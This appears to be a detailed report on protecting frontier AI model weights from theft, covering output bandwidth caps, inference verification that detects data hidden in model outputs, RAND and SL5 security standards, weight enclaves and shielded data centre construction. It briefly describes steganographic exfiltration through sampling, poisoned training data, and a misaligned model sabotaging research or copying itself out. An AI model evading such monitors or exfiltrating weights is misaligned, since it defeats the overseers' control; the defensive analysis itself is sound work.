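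A thief would do better to use only the spare capacity on the connection, because taking all of it would stop customers from receiving answers and somebody would notice. If the developer sets the cap at 40 megabits per second to leave room for busy periods, and average traffic is 32, then 8 megabits per second are free. At that rate, copying the 2 terabytes would take about 23 days.

Rate limits on individual accounts give only partial protection. SL3 already restricts how fast one account can query a model, and RAND gives 100 tokens per second as an example. At that speed, one account would need about 158 years to receive 2 terabytes of text. But 10,000 accounts could together receive a million tokens a second, and a thief who controls the server may not need an account at all.

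The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and said they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to introduce without severely harming it. Both groups could be right about different systems. A cluster that trains a model may need to send out little more than logs and measurements, so a strict cap would barely disrupt it, but a popular public service cannot operate under the same cap.

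### When the weights are not much larger than the outputs

An output-rate limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave, so it fails most obviously for small models. The same public service could transmit a 20-gigabyte model in about 83 minutes. RAND warns that rate limits may become unworkable if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities.

The assumption also fails when outputs are large. Video and some technical outputs take far more space than text. A language model also calculates a score for every possible next token before choosing one. If there are 100,000 possible tokens and each score takes 2 bytes, returning all the scores takes 200,000 bytes, 50,000 times as much as the 4 bytes for the chosen token. A developer who wants a low cap therefore has good reason to return only the text.

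Training across several sites also makes it hard to cap outbound data. The sites have to exchange updates to the model, and a full set of updates can be as large as the weights. A cap low enough to stop a thief would also stop the training, unless the developer found a way to send much less data.

Some secrets are so small that no practical cap protects them. A 25-kilobit-per-second connection could transmit a 256-bit encryption key in about a hundredth of a second. A thief who had already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps on a disk, would need only that key to read them. Research ideas can be almost as compact, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone can learn one just by seeing a screen. A cap also doesn't prevent distillation, in which an attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers, because it is meant to let those answers through.

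### Sending less and checking what leaves

A developer can lower the cap by processing outputs before they cross the boundary. Many models write long reasoning before they answer, and customers may not need to see it. If nine tenths of the tokens in the example were reasoning, removing them inside the protected setup would cut the traffic to 3.2 megabits per second. Copying 2 terabytes at that rate would take about 58 days instead of 5.8.

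Defenders can also compress the model's answers and lower the cap on outgoing data, so that stealing the weights takes longer. This works because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out, text compresses very well, while model weights are generally harder to compress. The paper also proposes stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable model would only answer short questions from a less capable "gateway" model, with its answers limited to a fixed number of bits, and the gateway model would write the full text for the user. This could greatly reduce traffic, but users would be reading the weaker model's writing.

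*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every message that leaves the server to a request that came in. A compromised server then cannot start sending data by itself, so the thief needs someone outside to make requests. The paper therefore combines this rule with identity checks on users and traffic monitoring.

A thief could still hide data inside answers that look normal. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and a compromised server could manipulate those choices to encode data. Inference verification checks whether the model would have produced the answers itself. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) introduces a statistical test for this. The developer can run it after every response, for as long as the service operates, while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level.

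Across four models, the test quickly caught simulated attackers who did not know the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch, and some who sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, the illustrative service would leak 30 kilobits per second, so stealing 2 terabytes would take about 17 years. The test would cover far more than 250 responses in that time and might well detect the leak. But leaking a 256-bit key at that rate would take fewer than 9,000 tokens. The paper therefore concludes that verification can slow the theft of large files but cannot prevent the theft of small secrets.

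A developer can set a separate limit on outbound data for each system, so that the busiest one doesn't determine the limit for all the others. The cluster that trains its next model can have a very low limit, while its public service has a higher one. This protects the new model until its release. After that, a thief will target the copy on the public service, where the limit is higher.

The developer could also split the public service evenly across, say, 100 protected setups. Each would need only 320 kilobits per second, so stealing 2 terabytes from one of them would take about 579 days. But the setups would probably all run the same software, so a flaw that let a thief into one could let them into the others. By taking a different part of the model from each, the thief would again need only 5.8 days.

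### The cap in the SL5 standard

The SL5 standard relies on the same idea. It builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls, in which control SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent data theft and test its defences at intervals it chooses. Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit on the data leaving each weight enclave, the isolated network that holds the weights at SL5. They want this limit to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft.

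They give no figure for the limit. Each organisation has to set its own, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long. They acknowledge that the control assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs, and they require other controls where that isn't true.

Their suggestions for saving capacity include moving systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, removing reasoning from answers, and combining results before sending them. The protected model could also write only a high-level plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside the enclave would carry it out. This resembles the gateway design. Organisations must move anything too large for the cap on encrypted physical media. They must also track the traffic and check it for hidden messages.

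Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem of the busy public service because their SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. They mainly have in mind a developer whose models do AI research internally. A developer that also sells access to a model needs another way to protect the copy its customers use.

RAND's SL5 benchmark allows no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave a completely isolated network by any route, physical or digital. That is 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 per cent of a 2-terabyte model, which is looser than the 5 per cent example for SL4. The SL4 limit on network connections still applies at SL5, though, because the benchmarks are cumulative. A fixed limit in gigabytes also protects a large model much better than a small one.

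### Anthropic's limits since 2025

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes them as "preliminary" controls on data leaving the computing environments that hold model weights. They were among more than 100 new security controls, and Anthropic considered them more experimental than most.

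Anthropic did not publish its egress limit. It expected that the limit would "over time" become low enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that it was not yet that low. This is a weaker claim than the one in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, which cites Anthropic as a company that uses egress limiting as a strong guarantee.

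To limit outbound data, Anthropic first had to find out what was leaving its systems and why, and this had already made suspicious transfers easier to detect. It also sees the limits as preparation for air-gapped networks, which it thinks may eventually be necessary.

Anthropic's output limit does not put it at SL4. The safety standard it was implementing covers criminal groups, corporate spies and insiders without access to the systems that process weights, but excludes states that target Anthropic specifically. SL4 also requires hardware to enforce such limits, and Anthropic does not say that its hardware does.

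Copies of the weights on other companies' machines may have different protection, and a thief would look for the copy with the loosest bandwidth limit. Anthropic lists controls that its outside partners must match, such as independent code review and penetration testing. The list does not include bandwidth limits, although it may not be complete.

Other developers may have begun similar work. Companies do not publish their security levels, but the speaker in *Security* personally estimates that most frontier companies are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced may have started on parts of SL4.

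### Which measures fit an existing data centre

RAND does not give lead times for the SL4 measures, but the work each one involves gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to add later.

| Measure | Can an existing data centre add it? | What could cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour wait before code changes | Yes | Slower work on the interface |
| Guards, visit records and device bans | Yes | Hiring guards and setting up checkpoints |
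| Removing cameras, radios and USB ports | Yes | Checking every machine |
| Continual attempts to send data out | Yes | Finding skilled testers |
| Logs behind a data diode | Yes, with some new equipment | Building a separate network for the logs |
| Slow outbound connections | Yes, once the traffic is small enough | Rebuilding tools and services to send less |
| Physically separate weight storage | Only if the building has room and the network can be divided | Moving machines, rewiring or leaving a shared cloud |
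| Specialised hardware at every interface | Not without new equipment | Designing and testing circuits, or manufacturing chips |
| Audited GPUs and network cards | Not by the developer alone | Cooperation from manufacturers |
| Confidential computing that resists physical attack | Not with the GPUs available in 2024 | Waiting for new chips |

The first four measures are late-bindable controls, which means a developer could prepare the rules and equipment in advance and introduce them when a model needs SL4 protection. The last four depend on decisions about buildings, networks and suppliers, so a developer that waits until then to start on them will probably be too late.

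The output limit falls between these groups. A slow cable is cheap, and a technician could install it in a day. But if researchers still use tools that send large files out, installing it will stop their work. The developer first has to measure its traffic, identify what is necessary, and redesign whatever sends too much. It can then lower the limit in stages.

A developer planning a new site could design it around these restrictions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with one-way data diodes and strict separation between systems. It concludes that developers could build them today with proven technology, but recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software and limited connections would make them unsuitable for most other uses.

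## From SL4 to SL5: air-gapped networks and weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 standard assumes the strongest attacker on RAND's scale, an OC5 operation with 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and access built up over decades. Such an attacker may already have access, for instance through a supplier or a telephone company, before the developer starts building its defences.

The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that started work in March 2025. About 100 people contribute to its technical work, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government security specialists and data centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues expect that when a company's models are close to doing all of its AI research, the company will get more and more of its value from internal research and less from selling access to its models. Other states would have strong reasons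 to steal those models or to stop a rival from having them.

Besides model weights, the standard protects research and software that would help someone build a similar model. It also protects the data that goes into a model, which an attacker could poison, and the model's answers, which an attacker could use to train an imitation. Thiergart and colleagues treat the AI as a possible insider too, since a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developer's) might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. They think defences against states also cover much of this risk, and the current version of the standard has no measures specifically for it.

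### RAND's 2024 benchmark

RAND gives developers two ways to store weights at SL5. One is a completely isolated network. Data rarely leaves it, and several people have to review and approve each transfer. Staff carry the data out on encrypted media that are easy to destroy, such as optical discs. Each disc can hold at most a hundredth of the weights, which is 20 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte model, and the discs count towards the monthly limit of 50 gigabytes. RAND expects developers to use this kind of network for training and for any research that needs direct access to the weights.

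The other option is a device based on the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key without releasing it. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites keep their most important keys in such boxes. RAND's version would hold a whole model, answer queries and allow limited fine-tuning, but would have no function for outputting the weights. RAND considers this far more robust than the other approaches in its report, and expects developers to use it for every model in service, whether for customers or staff. A developer could train a model in the isolated network, load it into one of these devices there, and take only the device outside.

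RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It could not say how the boxes would share the work of running a large model, or how a developer would copy weights between them when demand grew. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, still describes a similar "secure weight module" as a proposal. The closest substitute today is the trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor, but chipmakers did not design it to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable states.

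The rest of RAND's SL5 benchmark tightens what a developer already does at SL4.

| Area | What SL5 adds |
|---|---|
| Independent security layers | Eight instead of four |
| Guards | Several armed guards at all times |
| Staff access | Nobody, however trusted, works with the system alone |
| Inspections | Frequent checks, for example weekly, for drill holes, hidden devices and swapped cables |
| Timing of answers | Computing time that does not depend on the values of the weights |
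| Critical hardware | Mathematical proof that key components work correctly |
| Encryption keys | No way to recover a lost key, even if the data is lost with it |
| Suppliers | Software and hardware made in-house or recommended by an extremely reliable source |
| Outages | No exceptions to security rules, even to repair a system that is down |

RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND had left out measures that needed novel research, but many of the remaining ones still needed development. It also thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to implement them all.

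### How the standard is written

RAND's benchmark requires a developer to isolate its weights but doesn't specify most of the engineering. Thiergart and colleagues give more detail in a control overlay, a document that adapts an existing catalogue of security controls to a particular use. Theirs adapts NIST SP 800-53, which high-security organisations commonly use.

Many controls in the catalogue contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. Control CM-7(5), for example, requires an organisation to list the software it allows, block everything else, and review the list at an interval of its choice. The overlay keeps this text and adds that the rule applies to weight enclaves and that nobody may write and run code interactively there. SC-7 lets an organisation choose whether to separate its public systems from its internal ones physically or only through software. The overlay marks this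 choice as not applicable because an SL5 network has no public systems.

A company that already follows the NIST catalogue can use this overlay to see quickly what it would have to add. But NIST did not write the overlay. The agenda for NIST's July 2026 workshop lists a talk about it by Lisa Thiergart, in the same session as a talk on a separate data centre security framework from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards.

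The June 2026 edition contains 43 controls in 10 families, according to Thiergart and colleagues. These are only the measures with long lead times, so a company that put all 43 in place would still not be at SL5. It would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards. The complete overlay is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information, but that part does not exist yet.

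### The network and the enclaves inside it

The SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Staff use it to develop and train the protected models and to run them inside the company. The network can span several data centres and offices, even in different cities, but every place with access must meet the same physical security requirements, so researchers cannot connect from home or from an ordinary office.

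The SL5 network contains weight enclaves, which are isolated subnetworks that hold the weights and every system that reads them directly. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying the model's internal workings all take place there. Other work, including work with less dangerous models, takes place in the rest of the SL5 network.

This division lets a developer apply its strictest rules to a small amount of software. IFP, a US think tank, notes that leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code. Nobody could check all of it well enough to stop a state, but a developer has a better chance with the few programs it needs to train and run one model.

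Each enclave must fit inside a single facility. A developer can have enclaves at several facilities but may not connect them directly over a network, so large transfers between them must be made on encrypted hard drives or similar media.

Only signed code may run inside an enclave. The developer tests and evaluates each program, then adds a cryptographic signature, which the AI chips check before running the program. An intruder who gets into an enclave therefore cannot simply install a program that copies the weights. The intruder might still combine approved operations in an order that leaks data, so the developer also has to check what its approved programs can do together.

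Traffic between facilities passes through at least two encryptors in a row, made by different companies, in line with the US National Security Agency (NSA)'s Rule of Two. If an attacker knows of a flaw in one device, the other's encryption still protects the data. If a state had a 10 per cent chance of breaking each device, and the two chances were independent, it would have a 1 per cent chance of breaking both. That chance would be higher if the two companies used the same chip or code.

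Each encryptor must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for encryption equipment. Government contractors can get devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether commercial devices are good enough, or how to keep a link running when an encryptor breaks. A safe encryptor blocks all traffic when it fails, so adding a second one in series makes an interruption more likely.

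### A training job inside an enclave

Suppose a company wants to train a new model on text and code from the internet. The data first arrives in a staging area, physically separate from the company's internal systems. Software scans it for content meant to attack an AI, such as examples that would teach the model a hidden behaviour. Suspicious items go into quarantine, where people review all of them or a sample. The company records which scanner version checked each item, so that it can repeat the check when the scanner improves. The data that passes can then move to the SL5 network, presumably on physical media.

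An air gap does not protect against harmful data that the company carries across it. Thiergart and colleagues say that even the best scanners are insufficient against sophisticated attackers and that fully solving the problem will take research breakthroughs. The SL5 network is therefore better suited to preventing weight theft than to blocking poisoned data.

Engineers write the training program in the wider SL5 network, where they can try it on smaller models that don't need an enclave. Once it works, they have it tested and signed, then send it into the enclave. The training runs in one building, and backup copies of the partly trained model stay inside the enclave. Progress reports and error messages are small enough to cross the boundary.

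The routine becomes much slower when something goes wrong. In an ordinary data centre, an engineer can log in to the faulty machine, inspect it and try a repair straight away. In an enclave, the engineer has to work from the error messages, reproduce the fault outside, write a fix, and get it tested and signed. Some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together, so fixing them may take several attempts. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate how much training time a company would lose this way.

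### An internal query

Once the model is trained, a researcher in the company's San Francisco office asks it to design an experiment, using a terminal on the SL5 network in a secured room. The request goes through the encryptors between the office and the data centre, then enters the enclave through a restricted interface. The model generates an answer, and software in the enclave can remove the model's reasoning before sending the answer back.

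If the model's answer includes new code, that code cannot run in the enclave, because nobody has signed it. It runs instead in the wider network, on a separate physical or virtual machine with few privileges. The results go back to the model, which can suggest the next experiment. Thiergart and colleagues let such code run without full human review, because a company that automates its research could not wait for a person to check every experiment. The wider network would contain a lot of unreviewed code written by AI. If the model were misaligned, or an attacker had manipulated it, this code would be an obvious way for the model to cause damage.

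The cap on outbound data limits how many experiments the model can run. In RAND's SL4 example, the data sent out each year can total at most 5 per cent of the size of the weights. A 2-terabyte model could then send out about 780 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each. If 10,000 copies of the model each wrote a 1,000-token program, sending the programs out would take about three and a half hours. A company that wanted to automate most of its research would need a higher cap, or have to let weaker models outside the enclave write most of the code.

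### Training spread over several sites

A company may want to train one model at several sites because no single site has enough electricity or chips. In a common method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. The sites then exchange and combine the changes they calculate, called gradients. A full set of gradients can be as large as the model, so one exchange for a 2-terabyte model would take about 20 years at the SL4 example's rate of 25 kilobits per second.

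A courier who takes 2 terabytes on hard drives to another site every day would move an average of 185 megabits per second, more than 7,000 times as much as the capped connection. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange gradients once a day on physical media during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.

A three-month training run would then have about 90 exchanges. Sites usually exchange gradients after every training step, and a run has many thousands of steps. With only one exchange a day, the sites' copies of the model would drift apart and become harder to combine. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules, or may need very different methods.

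The daily drives would also be a new target for thieves. Someone who stole them and their encryption keys would learn a great deal about the model even if the cap on the network connection worked. Under RAND's stricter benchmark of 50 gigabytes a month, a single 2-terabyte exchange would take 40 months if each site counts as its own isolated network.

Nobody yet knows whether a long-distance connection can be made safe enough against a state, even with several encryptors in a row. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their main open questions and ask for outside analysis. They may be able to relax the rule on physical media if such a connection proves safe enough. Otherwise, a company will probably have to do its largest training runs at a single site. Its remote offices might also be unable to use the model, because the model's answers travel over the same kind of connection.

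Thiergart and colleagues have also not decided whether an enclave needs its own building or only its own room or rack. Trials may help answer such questions. *Guy*, the research programme MATS's profile of one of the standard's authors, says the team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies.

### RAND's data centre for finished models

RAND's August 2026 design for secure data centres covers only inference, so it avoids the problem of training across sites. The developer still needs to give the same protection to the sites where it trains its models, or a thief will target those sites instead.

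With data diodes between the parts of the data centre, questions could enter through one diode and answers could leave through another. An intruder who sent commands in with the questions would get no reply through the first diode. To steal anything, the intruder would have to hide it in the outgoing answers.

RAND also calls for formal verification of the most critical parts. Engineers describe exactly what a component should do, then prove mathematically that its design does this in every possible case. Ordinary testing covers only the cases someone thought to try. Such proofs are practical only for simple designs, which is one reason RAND wants each part to have as few features as possible. A proof also can't reveal that the description was wrong or that a factory secretly altered the chip.

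Comer and Young (2026) reached similar design choices earlier. Their March slide presentation, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, explains how they designed a data centre to withstand attacks by a state. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with the losses a system must prevent rather than a list of possible attacks. They listed every step that a generic data centre performs, removed the steps and features it could do without, and worked out what each remaining part must never do. Then they repeated the process in more detail.

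| Design question | Choice by Comer and Young | Likely cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The data centre works intermittently and tolerates delays | No instant answers around the clock |
| Software and connections | Fixed software and no networking | No quick updates and no links to other services |
| Type of design | Custom-built for one purpose | Higher design costs and little use for anything else |
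| Deliveries | Restricted physical inputs | Slower replacement of parts |
| People on site | As few as possible | Slower repairs |

Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". They do not explain why in their slides, but their method suggests a reason. A general-purpose data centre has to accept new software, so it needs signatures, reviewers and waiting periods to keep malicious software out, and each of these can fail. A data centre with fixed software does not accept updates in normal operation, so an attacker cannot get in through them.

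This judgement comes from a design exercise, and nobody has built both kinds of data centre and compared how well they resist attack. It is also more useful for running models than for developing them. A company that trains models has to change its software constantly, so it can remove only some of the features that attackers might use. Weight enclaves are a compromise that puts very restricted systems around the weights and keeps the network outside them more flexible.

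RAND's claim that developers can build its design today is consistent with its 2024 conclusion about SL5. The 2024 benchmark has to work for training, research and busy public services, and depends partly on a device that nobody has built. The 2026 design does one job, for users who can accept restrictions such as limited physical access. RAND is claiming that the necessary technology exists, not that anyone has tested a complete data centre, and it urges interested organisations to start on detailed design and prototypes.

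### Whether any system could withstand this attacker

Some experts told RAND that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, and there are practical reasons to share their doubts. A model is harder to protect than a secret document because people need to use it every day. Its weights have to be readable somewhere while the chips run, and staff have to maintain the chips and replace broken ones. An attacker with years to prepare could try hundreds of approaches through software, suppliers or employees.

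Companies might also weaken the rules to keep their business running. Even RAND's "completely isolated network" may have outside connections for uses critical to production. A company under commercial pressure could classify many uses as critical and end up with an ordinary network that it still calls isolated.

Defenders of SL5 can reply that RAND's definition requires only a plausible claim to thwart most such operations, so a developer could meet it and still lose its weights. If its defences stopped 60 per cent of such operations and two states each tried once, independently, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

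Even so, SL5 could be worth having if it delayed a theft by years or forced a state to spend far more on the attempt. A state that needs insiders and several rare software flaws to steal one model has fewer of both left for other targets and runs a greater risk of discovery.

No test can settle the dispute, because no company can hire 1,000 people to attack it for several years. A lack of known thefts would also prove little, since the best attackers try to leave no trace. A developer can only argue that its defences should work. It can support parts of that argument by measuring how much data a cable carries and checking a proof about a simple circuit, but it has much weaker evidence that its scanners catch poisoned data or that none of its staff works for a foreign state. Thiergart and colleagues list both as open questions, and think companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough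 without government help.

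## Buildings: shielding, zones and construction time

An SL5 network has no outside connection, but its machines still give off radio waves and sound, draw power from the grid and send signals along cables. Someone outside the building may be able to record these, so Thiergart and colleagues also set rules for the building. They take most of them from ICD 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It covers SCIFs, the rooms and buildings where the government keeps its most sensitive intelligence. ODNI wanted uniform rules so that one agency could use another's rooms.

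### How a building leaks

A changing electric current produces radio waves. Chips switch their currents billions of times a second, and the pattern can depend on the data they are handling. Cables act as antennas for these signals, and even a water pipe can pick one up inside the building and carry it out. A server's power draw also varies with its work, so someone measuring the supply line may learn something about that work.

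The simplest defence is distance. In open space the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so an attacker listening from 100 metres receives a hundredth of the power they would at 10 metres. But a hall 100 metres square needs a site of 9 hectares to have 100 metres of clear ground on every side, compared with about 1.4 hectares for 10 metres. Distance also helps much less against a signal that travels along a wire or pipe.

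Shielding surrounds the equipment with a continuous layer of metal. Engineers measure its effect in decibels, and every 10 decibels cuts the power that gets through by a factor of ten. A shield rated at 60 decibels (an illustrative figure) lets through a millionth of the power, which has the same effect as moving the attacker 1,000 times further away.

A large opening can make a shield ineffective. A signal at 1 gigahertz has a wavelength of 30 centimetres, so it passes easily through an air duct a metre wide. Engineers can cover the duct with a metal honeycomb, whose deep, narrow cells let air through but block the radio waves. The honeycomb also slows the air needed to cool the chips.

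Filters on the power lines let the ordinary supply current in and stop faster variations from getting out. They do little to hide slow changes, such as the jump in demand when a training run starts. An attacker could infer from those changes when a company is training a model, but not what its weights are.

### What the SL5 standard takes from ICD 705

Thiergart and colleagues divide a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Every system with network access to protected information, including terminals in a remote office, must be in a Red Zone. Black Zones have no network path to that information, though they can be in the same building.

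Walls, floor and ceiling must enclose a Red Zone without gaps. It may have windows only if a safety code requires them, and they must stay shut and block radio waves and light. Openings for air, power and fire suppression must not weaken the enclosure. A Red Zone also needs radio shielding and its own power conditioning, and must not contain wireless devices.

The walls of a SCIF can be quite ordinary. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the detailed US rules. Its standard wall is three layers of plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound insulation between them and sealant at the top and bottom. Some sites add steel mesh or plywood. The wall is meant to slow intruders down and show signs of damage, while alarms and guards deal with the intruders.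 Vaults are much stronger. Builders can make them from reinforced concrete at least eight inches thick, use welded steel plates where the structure rules out concrete, or install an approved modular vault.

The sound requirement matters more in an office than in a server hall, where it would do little because the fans are loud and nobody discusses secrets. Thiergart and colleagues ask for walls that make loud speech unintelligible from outside the room, to prevent eavesdropping. But according to the US Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), such soundproofing protects against accidental overhearing, not against deliberate recording.

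A company may be able to drop such rules, because Thiergart and colleagues require only an "applicable subset" of ICD 705. The subset depends on whether the company is worried mainly about stolen weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage, stolen research ideas and misbehaving AI. They do not specify which rules belong to each subset, so an architect cannot yet use the standard as a complete list of requirements.

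Several other rules affect the layout of the site:

- **Alarm response.** Guards must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is accessible outside approved containers, or within 15 minutes if staff lock it away when they leave. Nobody can lock a running AI cluster in a safe, so the 5-minute limit probably applies. US rules for SCIFs allow up to 15 minutes where there are other layers of security around the room, such as a fence or a controlled building, but the SL5 standard does not mention this exception.
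- **Entrances.** Every entrance and exit needs a vestibule with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. At least one vestibule would have to be large enough for a server rack.
- **Cable runs.** Traffic from a weight enclave must travel through hardened conduit or alarmed cable carriers once it leaves the Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. Thiergart and colleagues describe this elsewhere as protection for nearby connections, which is more realistic. No company could guard a pipe all the way from a rural data centre to San Francisco.
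- **Racks.** Systems that process protected models need shielded racks built to an NSA specification called 94-106, in addition to the shielding around the room.

These rules go well beyond ordinary practice. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, outside classified settings, current data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against emissions. A developer that builds to the usual commercial standards will therefore probably have to modify the hall afterwards.

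### Converting a finished hall

Suppose a company has just finished an AI hall that measures 100 metres by 100 metres and is 10 metres high. The racks are running, pipes supply them with cooling water, and large ducts remove the remaining heat. The company then decides the hall must become a Red Zone.

Its walls, floor and ceiling have a total area of 24,000 square metres. This is 75 times the area the company would have to shield in an office SCIF 10 metres square and 3 metres high, which has 320 square metres. The company has to fit the shield around equipment already in place and cannot use a ready-made shielded room.

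| Part of the hall | Problem | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Walls and ceiling | They keep out rain but not radio waves | Move the pipes and cable trays that are in the way, then add a continuous metal lining |
| Floor | The shield has to continue under the racks | Disconnect and move the racks, lay the shield and put them back |
| Air ducts | They leave large holes in the shield | Fit honeycomb covers and perhaps stronger fans |
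| Cooling pipes | They can carry signals outside | Drain the system, add sections that do not conduct electricity and seal the gaps |
| Power feeds | They have no suitable filters | Switch off the supply, install filters and find space for them |
| Network cables | Copper cables carry signals through the shield | Replace them with optical fibre and build protected routes |
| Doors and loading bay | They open straight into the hall | Build vestibules and move some entrances |
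| Pump and electrical rooms | Repair staff have to pass through the Red Zone | Move the equipment or escort every visitor |

The company could do some of this one section at a time, but it would have to switch off many of the racks to work on the floor, main pipes and power feeds, because these serve large parts of the hall. Holland & Knight's *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025) says that tenants cannot stay in a SCIF during the renovations it describes, and that a retrofit may cost more than a complete rebuild. The guide is mainly about offices, whose occupants can move to temporary rooms, but a company can't easily find temporary space for tens of thousands of AI chips.

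The finished lining must also be easy to inspect. The Department of Defense wants designers to keep the space near a secure wall clear, including above false ceilings and below raised floors, because inspectors may need to look for signs of tampering. In data centres, those ceiling and floor spaces are convenient for running pipes and cables.

Shielding each rack instead of the whole hall would still require openings in the shielding for power, coolant and the huge amounts of data that racks exchange with their neighbours. A filter cannot easily remove unwanted high-frequency signals from a copper data cable, because the data itself travels at high frequencies. The company would probably have to use fibre for every data connection that leaves a rack, which may not suit chips designed to work together over copper.

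### What a retrofit can and cannot change

The company can still make an existing hall considerably more secure by hiring guards, replacing locks, adding alarms and cameras, blocking windows and putting a few sensitive systems in shielded racks. Solid concrete walls may already meet the SCIF construction rules, which allow builders to reuse existing walls of brick, concrete or similar material. The company could also protect a modest cluster by shielding a small room inside the hall, which is much easier than shielding the whole hall.

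An operator retrofitting an existing data centre cannot move it further from a public road or a neighbour's building unless it buys the land between them. The roof may already be too near its load limit to carry a shield. The operator also cannot easily change where power and water enter, because the grid connection, pump rooms and racks all depend on those routes. The Department of Defense advises designers to keep utilities outside secure areas and put the most sensitive rooms in the middle of a large building, on an upper floor or in the basement. An architect can do both fairly easily at the design stage, but moving a finished plant room requires a separate construction project.

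A company also can't change how an existing building was constructed. Before anyone awards a contract to build a SCIF, an official has to approve a construction security plan. The plan can require identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections, and the builders are normally US citizens or permanent residents working for US companies. An AI company that used ordinary contractors has no record of such controls. It can search for hidden devices later, but searching inside poured concrete would be hard. The US government does put SCIFs into existing buildings, so it evidently accepts some of this risk. It is less clear whether a company should accept it when facing an attacker with a billion dollars and several years to prepare.

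Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. The essay asks the US government to study which government and commercial sites it could convert, then build small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them. These facilities could also secure models in an emergency if they turn out to be dangerous after training.

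### How long building and accreditation take

Accreditation is the formal decision that a SCIF meets the rules and may operate. Holland & Knight says it typically takes 12 to 18 months, possibly longer as demand grows. The firm expects demand to grow because, by its account, ODNI overhauled ICD 705 in 2025 and now requires radio shielding in the room's basic structure. It says many existing SCIFs will need a complete rebuild, and contractors have four to five years to carry out their plans. The firm dates ICD 705 to 2008, two years before it took effect, so its account of the directive calls for some caution. Its estimate of accreditation time is probably more reliable, because it is closer to the firm's everyday work with landlords and tenants.

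Much of this time can overlap with design and construction. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants the accrediting official to see the security plans before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs contracts. *Secure Design* (Kimball, 2026) gives architects' clients similar advice. The Department of Defense has staff send questions about emissions to a specialist during planning, while some details are still unknown, to avoid expensive changes later.

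An AI data centre also needs permits, a grid connection and construction, each of which takes time. If the company is waiting for electricity anyway, it can use that time to design the shielding and start on accreditation. Deciding on security measures late may add delay, because a new fence line, guard post or power route could require changes to existing permits. Permit applications can also conflict with secrecy, because the Department of Defense does not allow drawings that identify a SCIF in publicly releasable documents, while a local authority may publish the plans it receives.

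In an illustrative case, a hall takes 6 months to design and 18 to build, a retrofit takes 3 months to plan and 9 to carry out, and accreditation takes 15 months. The accreditation time is the middle of Holland & Knight's range, and the other times are assumptions without a source.

| When the company specifies the security | What happens | When the secure hall is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Before design starts | Accreditation runs alongside design and construction | About month 24, if the final inspection finds no faults |
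| After the design is finished | Architects spend another 4 months changing it | About month 28 |
| After the hall opens, with accreditation alongside the retrofit | The hall shuts for 9 months | About month 39 |
| After the hall opens, with accreditation after the retrofit | The hall shuts for 9 months or more | About month 51 |

Even in the better of the two retrofit cases, the company waits 15 months after deciding it needs the protection, but the SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. If the chips have a useful life of five years, a nine-month shutdown also wastes 15 per cent of that life.

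The delay could be longer than Holland & Knight's figure, which comes from rooms that are mostly far smaller than an AI hall. It could be shorter for a company that certifies its own building, since the company wouldn't have to wait for a government official, though it would still need the drawings, inspections and tests.

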